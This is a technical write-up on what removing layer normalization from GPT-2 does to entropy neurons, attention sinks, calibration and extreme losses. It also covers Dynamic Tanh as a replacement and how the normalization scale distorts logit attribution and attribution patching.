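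The first version of the paper by Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that GPT-2 models can perform comparably without it. The experiments support this narrower claim better, because they show that a model can learn to work without normalization but not that the original model doesn't use it.

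### How much of the cost comes from the final layer

Entropy neurons in the last MLP layer need only the final normalization, so the most relevant measurement for them is how much removing that layer harms the model. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 by fine-tuning two versions of each model, one without any normalization and one that kept the final normalization layer.

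Their method fades out all the selected layers together instead of freezing them one by one. Each layer computes a mixture of the normal and the fixed version:

$$g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma\;+\;(1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma\;+\;\beta$$

The number $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training, $c$ is a fixed scale, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of learned weights that starts as a copy of $\gamma$. Removing the layers simultaneously works if the change is gradual enough, so Heimersheim's failed run seems to have failed because its changes were abrupt.

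The table gives losses on the filtered Pile.

| GPT-2 model | Final layer kept | All layers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.837 | 2.842 | +0.004 |
| Medium | 2.594 | 2.619 | +0.026 |
| Large | 2.491 | 2.481 | −0.010 |
| XL | 2.384 | 2.400 | +0.016 |

The differences are small and in one case negative. There is only one result per setting, so some of them could be chance.

Experiments with repeated runs exist only for much smaller models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They gradually removed normalization during training and used six random seeds per setting. Removing the final normalization layer along with the others raised the loss by at most 0.008, after they excluded one unusually bad run. But such small models may never develop entropy neurons, and nobody appears to have looked for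 them in these models.

The comparison in GPT-2 probably understates what entropy neurons contribute. Kanavalau and colleagues trained both versions with an added loss that pushes the scale before the final normalization layer towards one fixed value. Entropy neurons work by changing that scale, so the training may have weakened them even in the version that kept the layer. The total effect of removing all normalization is harder to dispute. Compared with the fine-tuned controls of Baroni and colleagues, removing it raised the loss on the filtered Pile by at most 0.047, including any increase from losing the entropy neurons' effect.

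### The neurons keep their weights but lose their effect

To find confidence neurons, Baroni and colleagues divided the length of each last-layer neuron's output vector by the neuron's LogitVar, which is low for neurons with little direct effect on the logits. Of the 4,096 last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Medium, neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 had the highest ratios in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model. In all three models, these neurons wrote mostly into the null space of the unembedding.

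Baroni and colleagues then mean-ablated the neurons on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. In the original model, neuron 3144 had the largest effect on the loss. Ablating all three together lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the LN-free model, neither changed measurably.

The lack of effect in the LN-free model is expected, because a last-layer neuron that writes into the null space can affect the output only through the normalization scale, which is fixed in that model.

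The neurons' output vectors stayed in the null space during fine-tuning, even though the neurons had become useless for prediction. This outcome was less certain beforehand, because fine-tuning could have turned the vectors towards directions that affect the logits and so given the neurons a new function.

Entropy neurons cannot regulate the model's confidence in the same way once layer normalization (LN) is removed. A last-layer neuron in an LN-free model can only add multiples of one fixed pattern to the logits. To make a prediction flatter, it would have to lower the leading token's logit relative to the others, but the leading token changes from text to text. The nearest substitute would be a general pattern such as token frequency, which would flatten some predictions and sharpen others.

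The models also had little time to change after the final layer was frozen. GPT-2 Medium trained for another 312 steps, or about 160 million tokens, while Large trained for 66 steps and XL for 78. Weight decay alone would hardly have shrunk an unused neuron. With GPT-2 Medium's settings, it would have reduced a weight by at most about 0.3% over the whole run, if it worked in the usual way. The neurons' survival is therefore weak evidence about what much longer training would do to them.

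### What the small change in loss means

The contrast between 3% and 0.1% in the original GPT-2 Medium is good evidence that the three neurons act like a temperature. It is not evidence that they act at the right moments. Suppose a model is well calibrated and we multiply all its logits by $1+\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, the average changes in entropy and loss are approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\epsilon\,V,\qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\,V,$$

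where $V$ is the average variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. The loss changes much less because a calibrated model is already at the best temperature, where a small step in either direction costs almost nothing. The entropy changes $2/\epsilon$ times as much as the loss, so making all logits 7% larger would give a ratio of about 30, the same as in the ablation. A general change of temperature would thus look the same in these two averages as the loss of three well-timed neurons.

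A separate test in GPT-2 Small addresses whether the missing neurons explain the higher loss after normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control, which brought its entropy down to that of the LN-free model. But its loss was still about 0.06 lower than the LN-free model's, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models on the filtered Pile. Most of the gap must therefore come from other effects of removing normalization, though ablating all the entropy neurons might show that they account for somewhat more of it.

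Fine-tuning alone also weakened the neurons, so the control is the fairer baseline for the LN-free model. The drop to zero is smaller when measured from that baseline.

### The opposite effect in GPT-2 XL

According to the post that accompanies Baroni and colleagues' paper, the top three neurons reduce the model's confidence in GPT-2 Small but appear to increase it in GPT-2 XL. Their combined effect is also about ten times weaker in XL.

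The paper's July 2025 version states the opposite direction for XL. Its appendix calls XL the exception because ablating the neurons there increased confidence. But ablation also increased confidence in Medium, where it lowered the entropy, so XL would not be an exception. The post's wording fits the rest of the results, and the sentence in the appendix is probably a mistake.

A reversal would not contradict the mechanism, because a neuron can also raise confidence by cancelling part of what is already in the null space. The selection rule doesn't distinguish these neurons from those that lower confidence.

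Baroni and colleagues suggest that the weaker effect in XL may be due to its unembedding. The unembedding's singular values fall off less sharply in the larger GPT-2 models, so XL has a less distinct null space. If that is the reason, some of the neurons' effect in XL could also be direct.

### Shorter first tokens, but most sinks remain

Removing normalization changed the length of the first token's vector much more than it changed how much attention that token receives. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, attention in layer 3 makes the vector grow from a length of about 500 to 3,600, and the last few layers shrink it again. In the model without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, much like that of other tokens.

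The share of GPT-2 Medium's 384 attention heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% (95% confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% (42.0% to 48.5%). A head counted as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention.

Most sinks in this model therefore don't need an oversized first token, which agrees with Li's experiment on GPT-2 Small.

The drop of 10 percentage points is hard to interpret. Baroni and colleagues don't report a sink rate for the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone may have caused some of the drop, as it did with the entropy neurons. The sink rate also only counts heads above a threshold, so it doesn't measure how strong each sink is. A head whose attention to the first token fell from 80% to 35% would still count as having a sink, while one that fell from 31% to 29% would not. The average attention to the first token would show whether the remaining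 sinks became weaker.

The result may not carry over to other model families. In Llama-3-8B, Li's intervention on the largest coordinates nearly abolished the attention sink, so removing normalization from that model could have a much larger effect. Nobody appears to have published a trained Llama model with normalization removed. Baroni and colleagues started on Pythia but did not finish, and they still list models beyond GPT-2 as an open question in their conference slides.

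### What the added loss could have caused

Two facts suggest that the loss added to even out the scale was not the main cause of the change in the first token, though it could have contributed, because it penalizes any token whose scale differs from the average. First, the loss applies only just before the final normalization, where the first token has already shrunk in the original model, so a model could keep a huge first token in its middle layers with little penalty. Second, Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the added loss. They report this in one sentence, without measurements, and the runs were presumably on the smaller models, since the larger ones failed without the loss.

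The frozen scales are a more likely cause of the shorter first-token vector. Once a layer divides every token's vector by the same number, an oversized first-token vector is still several times too long when it enters the next MLP or attention layer. Training then favours a shorter vector, whether or not an added loss penalizes its length. The evidence that the frozen scales also affect the sink rate is weaker, because Baroni and colleagues report no sink rate for the runs without the added loss.

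The added loss is a more serious complication for entropy neurons because it applied from the start of fine-tuning, while the final normalization still worked and the neurons could still act through it. Suppose the average scale is 10 and an entropy neuron raises it to 10.5 on one token. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value for GPT-2 Small and Medium, the penalty on that token is $0.1\times0.5^2=0.025$ nats. Ablating a single entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small typically changes the loss by at most 0.04 nats, so the penalty could cancel much of the neuron's benefit. The added loss fell quickly at the beginning of fine-tuning, so the scale had become more even before Baroni and colleagues froze the final normalization layer, and the neurons may have lost part of their influence by then.

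The added loss could also have given entropy neurons a use that the ablations would not detect. A neuron that writes into the null space can lengthen a vector whose scale is below average without changing the prediction, so it is well suited to evening out the scale. This role would help preserve the neuron's weights. Ablating the neuron would then raise the added loss but leave the prediction loss unchanged, and Baroni and colleagues report only the prediction loss and the entropy.

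Their control can't settle this, because it lacks both the added loss and the frozen scales. A second control, trained with the added loss but with all normalization left in place, would show how much that loss alone weakens the neurons and shortens the first token's vector. The added loss also doesn't fix the overall scale. Kanavalau and colleagues point out that its target is recomputed from each batch, so the scales of all tokens can grow together without increasing this loss. In an LN-free model, such growth makes every logit larger and the model more confident.

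## Does a model need its final normalization to stay calibrated?

A model probably doesn't need its final normalization to stay calibrated on ordinary text. GPT-2 models without normalization are more overconfident than the originals, but their calibration errors remain small. Normalization matters more on unusual text, because the fixed scale that replaces it doesn't limit how confident a model can be in a wrong prediction.

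### How much more confident the models become

In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues measured an average entropy of 2.86 nats for the original model and 2.53 for the LN-free one. The expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 to 3.4 percentage points. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

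They don't state these figures for the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone may explain some of the change. For GPT-2 XL they give all three models, on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Entropy minus loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | −0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | −0.182 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | −0.187 | 0.025 |

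If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss equals its average entropy. A loss above the entropy means the model is overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures calibration by the difference between the two, mainly to study text that models generate.

By this measure, all three XL models are overconfident. The LN-free model is worse than the original by 0.041, and fine-tuning accounts for 0.036 of that difference. The LN-free model even has higher entropy than the control. By contrast, the calibration error rises only when normalization is removed. The two measures can disagree because the calibration error uses only the top token's probability, while entropy depends on the whole distribution.

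The shift in GPT-2 Medium is about ten times larger than in GPT-2 XL. Medium's entropy fell by 0.33 nats, while its loss on the filtered Pile rose by 0.10. It's unclear why XL changed so much less. Baroni and colleagues trained XL with a sixth of Medium's peak learning rate and gave the added loss a tenth of the weight, so the difference may have little to do with model size.

### Are the missing entropy neurons to blame?

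The disabled neurons could explain the lower entropy in GPT-2 Small, because ablating the control's top three confidence neurons brought its entropy to about 2.785, matching the LN-free model. But the loss gap of about 0.06 remained, so the LN-free model was more overconfident at the same entropy. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the disabled neurons are not the whole cause.

The numbers for GPT-2 Medium support this. Ablating the original model's top three entropy neurons lowers entropy by 3%, or about 0.09 nats, which is about a quarter of the 0.33-nat difference between the original and LN-free models. Other entropy neurons and any other components that change the scale could also contribute to the difference, because fixing the scale disables all these effects at once.

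In XL, the top three neurons seem to raise confidence, so losing them should raise entropy. The LN-free model does have higher entropy than the control, but the neurons' effect in XL is so weak that the match may be a coincidence.

There are several other candidates:

- Attention and MLP layers now receive inputs of varying length. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this could impair whatever these layers contribute to the model's handling of uncertainty.
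- The removal procedure may itself do damage. Baroni and colleagues list it in their post as a possible cause of the higher loss, next to the missing normalization and the disabled neurons.
- The overall scale of the last hidden state may have grown during fine-tuning, which would enlarge every logit.
- Fine-tuning on OpenWebText fits a model's average confidence to that text, and the same confidence may be too high for the Pile.

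The April 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as a question for follow-up work.

A simple test would be to fit a single temperature for the LN-free model on held-out text from the Pile. If that brought the calibration error back to 0.019, the model would be too confident in general, and rescaling the final weights would fix it. Any remaining error would suggest that the model had become worse at adjusting its confidence to the particular token. A second useful test would be to fix only the final scale of the original GPT-2 Medium at its average and measure calibration without any training. Neither result appears to have been published.

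### Normalization limits every logit

The final normalization also keeps each logit within a range set by the model's weights, whatever the text and whether or not the model has entropy neurons.

After LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the scale, the vector $\hat x$ has a length of at most $\sqrt d$. With $W'_k$ for the row of the folded unembedding that belongs to token $k$, the logit is $z_k=W'_k\cdot\hat x+b_k$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

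$$|z_k-b_k|\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\lVert W'_k\rVert .$$

The same argument limits the gap between any token $j$ and the correct token $c$:

$$|z_j-z_c|\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\lVert W'_j-W'_c\rVert+|b_j-b_c| .$$

This in turn limits the loss. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens,

$$-\log p_c=\log\sum_j e^{z_j-z_c}\;\le\;\log N+\max_j\,(z_j-z_c).$$

With a final normalization, a model's loss has an upper bound that holds for every input. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses a similar bound, based on the size of the unembedding, to limit how far a model's probabilities can be from the true ones.

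With a fixed scale $\bar\sigma$, the first inequality becomes

$$|z_k-b_k|\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\tilde x\rVert}{\bar\sigma}\,\lVert W'_k\rVert ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the last hidden state after subtraction of its mean. The right-hand side grows with the length of $\tilde x$, so the limit is gone. Take three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1 and no bias, and suppose that the second token comes next. The loss is 2.14. If the hidden state becomes 100 times as long in the same direction, a model with normalization still has a loss of 2.14. With a fixed scale, the logits become 500, 300 and 100, and the loss is 200.

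### Losses in the millions

The LN-free version of GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, but its median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 documents account for the high average. Single tokens in them have losses of up to 5 million, and the mean loss across their tokens must have been roughly 400,000 to raise the average that much.

One of the documents is a computer program. Its first unusually high loss is 51, on a tab near the beginning. The losses then return to more normal values for over a hundred tokens, until an ordinary pair of brackets after "func init" has a loss of 600,000. Dozens of tokens after that have losses between about 7,000 and 480,000.

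Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to tokens (such as the tab) and combinations of tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, the dataset they used to fine-tune the model. But such a token is rarely enough to cause a failure. A million Pile documents contained 4.3 million tabs, yet only three documents in 10,000 failed. The fine-tuned control wasn't trained on these tokens during fine-tuning either, and its average loss on the same documents was 2.47.

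The size of the loss connects the failures to the bound on the logits, though Baroni and colleagues don't make this connection. A loss of 600,000 requires some wrong token's logit to be about 600,000 higher than the correct one's. GPT-2 XL has $d=1600$, so with a working final normalization and biases of ordinary size, the unembedding rows for these two tokens would have to be about 15,000 apart. Weights that large would have ruined the model's other predictions too, so the last hidden state must have had an enormous norm instead.

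The final layer's fixed scale explains why a long hidden state leads to an extreme loss, but not why the state became so long. The other missing normalization layers probably contributed. Normalization stops the length of a block's input from affecting the size of its output. Without it, a longer input produces a larger output, which makes the next block's input longer still. If each of XL's 48 blocks lengthened an unusual vector by 30%, it would end up nearly 300,000 times as long. Keeping only the final normalization might not prevent this growth, but it would keep the extra length from reaching the logits.

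Kanavalau and colleagues tested models with and without the final normalization layer, which allows a rough check of whether a model needs it to stay calibrated. The table shows how much higher each model's loss is on the unfiltered Pile than on the filtered version. A large difference suggests that the model handles unfamiliar tokens poorly.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuned control | LN-free (Baroni) | Only final layer kept (Kanavalau) | All layers removed (Kanavalau) |
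|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Medium | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Large | 0.116 | 0.235 | 0.295 | 0.173 |
| XL | 0.085 | 127.8 | 0.146 | 0.250 |

In XL, keeping the final normalization layer helped, but in Large the model that kept it did worse than the one without it. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL model, trained without any normalization, also had no catastrophic failure on this data. So removing normalization makes losses in the millions possible, but whether they occur depends on training. A test on 10,000 documents can easily miss a failure that affects one document in 100,000.

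Such failures would barely affect the calibration error. It weights every prediction equally, whether the loss is 10 or 5 million, so three documents in 10,000 can change it by less than 0.001. A model can therefore look well calibrated on average and still be far too confident in a few predictions.

### The final layer as an anchor for scale

Kanavalau and colleagues argue that the final normalization also matters during training. When their method, TaperNorm, begins to fade out a layer, it sets the layer's fixed scale $c$ to the value that best reproduces the normalized outputs:

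$$c^\star=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h\odot\gamma\rVert^2/r(h)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h\odot\gamma\rVert^2\bigr]},$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $r(h)$ its root mean square. This is an average of $1/r(h)$ in which long vectors count for more.

Without a final normalization, training can lower the loss just by lengthening the last hidden state, which multiplies all raw scores. Leaving out the bias, the loss then changes at the rate

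$$\nabla_h\mathcal L\cdot h=\sum_k p_k z_k-z_c\;\le\;-(1-p_c)\,m$$

whenever the correct token $c$ leads every other token by at least $m>0$. The right-hand side is negative, so training pushes the hidden state to become longer and the model more confident. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing".

The inequality covers only tokens that the model predicts correctly. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the rate is −0.30 if the top token comes next, but 1.70 for the second token and 3.70 for the third. The positive rates push the state to become shorter. The three rates add up to zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities, as they do for any set of logits. A model that is calibrated on its training text therefore gets no net push. Growth should continue only while the model is underconfident on that text, for instance because it has started to memorize it.

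A model with a final normalization can still enlarge all its logits, because training can increase the normalization's scale $\gamma$ or the unembedding weights. The normalization only prevents the logits from growing through the length of the hidden state.

The logits did grow rapidly when Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization layer without a substitute, in experiments with models of up to 30 million parameters. They prevented this by adding a loss like that of Baroni and colleagues, but with a target $s_{\text{tgt}}$ fixed at the average scale when the replacement begins. On a token with scale $s_t$, this loss counteracts growth with a force of about $2\lambda s_t(s_t-s_{\text{tgt}})$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the loss. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a target of 10, the force balances the rate of −0.30 in the example when the scale reaches about 10.15, so the state is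 only 1.5% too long.

The added loss term strongly suppressed the growth of the logits. The small models without any normalization then finished with a loss 0.8% to 1.8% above that of standard models, compared with 0.7% to 1.5% for models that kept the final normalization layer. Keeping that layer also made training more reliable across random seeds.

These results concern stability more than calibration. Kanavalau and colleagues measured the length of the logit vector, which can grow when every logit rises by the same amount, even though such a rise doesn't change the probabilities. They don't report entropy or calibration error, so we can't tell whether their models were overconfident.

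A fixed target also can't adjust confidence token by token as entropy neurons do, because the added loss penalizes differences in scale between tokens and the fixed map doesn't divide by each token's own scale. Without normalization, a model could still lower its confidence on a token by shortening the last hidden state, but the added loss would penalize that too unless the model compensated by adding length in the null space. The loss also doesn't restore the bound on the logits, because it acts only during training and nothing holds the scale near its target when the model later processes unfamiliar text. Kanavalau and colleagues leave open how robust their models are to outliers and to changes in the kind of text.

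In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) also found a small increase in average loss after removing all 25 normalization layers from a model the size of GPT-2 Small but with a different attention function and different neurons. Loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.009, but the removal run included 5,000 extra training steps, which may have hidden part of the increase. Somani aimed to prove properties of small circuits in the model, not to study its confidence.

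### Replacing the final layer with Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, the elementwise function $\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, is another way to do without normalization. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it to replace every normalization layer, including the final one, with a single learned number $\alpha$ for each layer. They had noticed that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs for many tokens together, often form an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. During training, $\alpha$ closely follows the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, so it partly normalizes them, but it scales every token by the same amount and is fixed once training ends.

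The two functions differ in how one coordinate affects another. For RMSNorm without its learned weights, *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) gives the derivative

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{y_i\,y_j}{d}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For two different coordinates, only the term with $y_iy_j$ remains. Through this term, a larger value in one coordinate shrinks all the others in proportion to their size, as an entropy neuron requires. The paper obtains Dynamic Tanh from this equation by decoupling the coordinates, which removes the link between them.

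In a vector with the coordinates 1, 1, 1 and 0, RMSNorm turns each 1 into 1.15. If the last coordinate rises from 0 to 3, each 1 becomes 0.58, half as much. Dynamic Tanh with $\alpha=0.5$ turns each 1 into 0.46, whatever the last coordinate is. Entropy neurons work by changing the length of the input. *SeeDNorm* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about gradients, which is that Dynamic Tanh approximates RMSNorm if that length is constant.

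A neuron could still weaken other signals in the coordinates it writes to, because tanh is flatter for large inputs. Suppose two coordinates each carry a signal of 0.2 after multiplication by $\alpha$, and the unembedding adds their tanh outputs to get $2\tanh(0.2)=0.39$. If a neuron adds 1 to one coordinate and subtracts 1 from the other, its own outputs cancel, but the sum falls by 57% to $\tanh(1.2)+\tanh(-0.8)=0.17$. To lower confidence in general, however, the neuron would need such pairs for nearly all the coordinates that carry the prediction, whereas RMSNorm shrinks everything with a single division. It is unknown whether training ever produces this arrangement.

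Dynamic Tanh does keep a limit on the logits. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1,

$$|z_k-b_k|\;\le\;\sum_i|\gamma_i\,W_{U,ki}|,$$

where $b$ is now the fixed contribution of $\beta$. A hidden state of any length therefore gives a finite loss, so the failure of LN-free GPT-2 XL could not occur in the same form.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With Dynamic Tanh, the final training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the 7B and 13B models and the same in the 34B and 70B models. This is the best evidence that large models can predict well without a final normalization, although the other groups that trained models with Dynamic Tanh got mixed results.

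Equal losses don't guarantee equal calibration, because a small adjustment to the temperature changes a calibrated model's entropy much more than its loss. If the logits have an average variance of 1, two models whose losses differ by 0.01 nats could differ in entropy by 0.14 nats.

The effect of replacing LayerNorm also depends on the amount of training data. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared models with 64 million parameters. After training on only 1 million tokens, the model with LayerNorm had memorized them and had a loss of 9.4 on new text, compared with 6.8 for Dynamic Tanh. With 118 million tokens, LayerNorm did better, with a loss of 3.6 compared with 4.3 for Dynamic Tanh. The paper attributes Dynamic Tanh's advantage on little data to the flat ends of tanh, which make it harder to memorize the training text. This may mean that Dynamic Tanh limits overconfidence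 when a model overfits, but a lower loss can come from either better calibration or better predictions.

Later replacements of this type have the same limitation for entropy neurons. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) proposes Derf, which applies $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$ to each coordinate separately and outperformed both normalization and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA.

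No published study appears to have measured calibration or looked for entropy neurons in a language model trained with one of these functions. The LLaMA pairs would suit such a test because the two models in each pair had the same training data and nearly the same final loss. Training another model with Dynamic Tanh everywhere except in the final normalization layer would show whether restoring that one division is enough for entropy neurons to form, and whether it improves calibration.

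## What do these mechanisms mean for methods that trace outputs to components?

Many methods for tracing a prediction back to parts of a model hold the normalization scale fixed. This leaves out nearly all of an entropy neuron's effect. It also makes estimates for ordinary attention heads inaccurate, because every component changes the scale a little. For the final normalization layer, researchers can avoid the error by recomputing the scale, which takes little compute. Models without layer normalization avoid the error too, but they can't be used to study the mechanisms that depend on it.

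### Crediting components with logits

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as a head or a neuron, adds to each logit. A researcher runs the model once, records the final scale $s$, and computes

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{W'c}{s},$$

where $c$ is the component's output after subtraction of its mean and $W'$ is the folded unembedding. Since every component has the same denominator, the credits add up exactly to the logits, apart from the fixed bias $b$.

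The exact effect is the difference between the model's logits and the logits after removal of $c$ from the last hidden state $r$, with a new scale $s_{-}$:

$$E(c)=\frac{W'r}{s}-\frac{W'(r-c)}{s_{-}}$$

Baroni and colleagues call this the direct effect because it leaves out the reactions of later layers. Stolfo and colleagues use that term for an effect with the scale frozen, so "exact effect" is less ambiguous. Rearranging the two formulas gives

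$$E(c)=\mathrm{DLA}(c)-\left(\frac{s}{s_{-}}-1\right)\bigl(z-b-\mathrm{DLA}(c)\bigr).$$

The last bracket is the part of the logits that comes from all other components. If removing $c$ shrinks the scale, that part grows, and direct logit attribution does not include this growth.

The omission can be large. In the earlier example, the null-space vector of length 200 raised the scale from 10 to 12.33.

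| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the vector | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Logit with the vector | 4.05 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| Exact effect | −0.95 | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 87% → 81% | 12% → 16% | 2% → 3% |

The vector changes every probability but gets zero credit for every token. The omission isn't visible in the result because the other components' credits, all divided by the larger scale, already add up to 4.05, 2.43 and 0.81. Stolfo and colleagues warn that researchers using conventional analyses could easily overlook entropy neurons for this reason.

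Exact effects don't sum to the output. Removing the vector changes the first logit by 0.95 in one direction, and removing everything else changes it by 4.05 in the other, so the effects sum to 3.11 instead of 4.05. Researchers who want contributions that sum to the output have to hold the scale fixed.

### An error that affects every component

The error can matter even for a component that doesn't write into the null space. Suppose a head adds 0.3 to a logit, all other components together add 10, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 1%. The other components then add about 10.1 instead of 10, so the head's exact effect is only 0.2, and direct logit attribution overstates it by half. The error is large because a small percentage of a large total can be comparable in size to one head's contribution.

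Baroni and colleagues measured this error for all attention heads in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. For the logit of the correct next token, they divided the average gap between direct logit attribution and the exact effect by the average size of the exact effect.

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
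| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| LN-free | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The first two intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may not have changed the error. The zero arises because a constant scale makes $s/s_{-}=1$, so the correction vanishes. Researchers also cannot correct the estimates with a single factor, because Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the two measures.

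Two measurement choices could make the 49% figure larger than the error that matters in practice. One concerns constants that all logits share. Suppose the logits are −25, −27 and −29. Multiplying them by 1.01 moves each by 0.25 to 0.29, but the differences between them, which determine the probabilities, change by only 0.02 to 0.04. Centring the logits removes the shared constant, but Baroni and colleagues don't mention doing this when they describe the measurement.

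The other choice is to remove a head's whole output, including its average. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared ways of ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the output with zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text.

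Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing the output of another last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit on tokens where the head had been adding to it. No attention or MLP layer comes after this head, so only the scale could have changed in response. In the example above, the same would happen if removing the head shrank the scale by 4%, because the other components' contribution would grow by about 0.4, more than the 0.3 lost with the head.

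Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for an ablated component. They estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct contribution is largest, the final scale offsets about 30% of that contribution on average. The per-token estimates were so noisy that they capped each one between 0% and 100%, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measure of its size.

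Some analyses can tolerate errors of this size. Rushing and Nanda argue that a search for a circuit (the small set of components that carries out a task) only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A 50% error seldom changes which components those are, though it can change whether a borderline component counts as important. Entropy neurons are an exception because their credit is close to zero regardless of their actual effect.

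### A side effect or a mechanism?

Rushing and Nanda regard the change in LayerNorm's scale as a side effect of ablation. Deleting a head creates hidden states that the model never had to handle, so the change may not be evidence of how the model works. They suggest either freezing LayerNorm during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

Freezing the scale makes sense for a head that copies a name, because the researcher wants to know what information the head supplies. For an entropy neuron, it removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested change the scale through their ordinary variation on web text, so their effect is not an artefact of an unusual intervention. Researchers who measure a component with the scale both frozen and unfrozen don't have to decide in advance which case applies. If most of the component's effect disappears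 when the scale is frozen, and the effect remains under mean ablation, the scale is probably part of how the component works.

### Does normalization spoil attribution patching?

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step from the residual stream to the logits. To find out what matters earlier in the network, researchers use activation patching. They choose two prompts of the same length, such as "After Priya and Leo finished lunch, Leo handed a book to" and a version in which Priya hands over the book. They run the second, "corrupted" prompt but replace one internal activation $a$ with its value from the first, "clean" prompt. If $f$ measures the model's preference for "Priya" over "Leo", the effect is

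$$\Delta=f(x_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-f(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

Each activation needs its own run, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. It is accurate only if $f$ is roughly linear between the two activations.

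Normalization makes that assumption doubtful. For example, a layer might rescale a residual stream with two coordinates to length 1. If the corrupted stream is (10, 0) and the clean one is (0, 10), patching changes the layer's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient at (10, 0) is zero along the first coordinate, because making the vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the output. The linear estimate of the patched output is therefore (1, 1). For a metric that depends only on the first coordinate, the estimated effect would be zero, even though that coordinate falls from 1 to 0. Neel Nanda, who described attribution patching in 2023, called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity".

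Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing layer normalization (LN) makes attribution patching more accurate. They used 480 prompts of this kind on GPT-2 Small and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work badly in models with normalization. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the fine-tuned control's. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the LN-free model was very slightly worse, by about one standard error if we treat the 12 layers as independent.

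Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear steps probably limit the method. This is the most natural reading, since they tested the method where normalization should have done the most harm. But the LN-free model also differs from the control in that its attention and MLP layers receive inputs of varying size, which could make their nonlinear steps harder to approximate and hide a real gain from removing normalization. Repeating both kinds of patching in the original model with every scale frozen would show how much of the error there comes from normalization. The test also covered only one task and only whole residual streams, not single heads.

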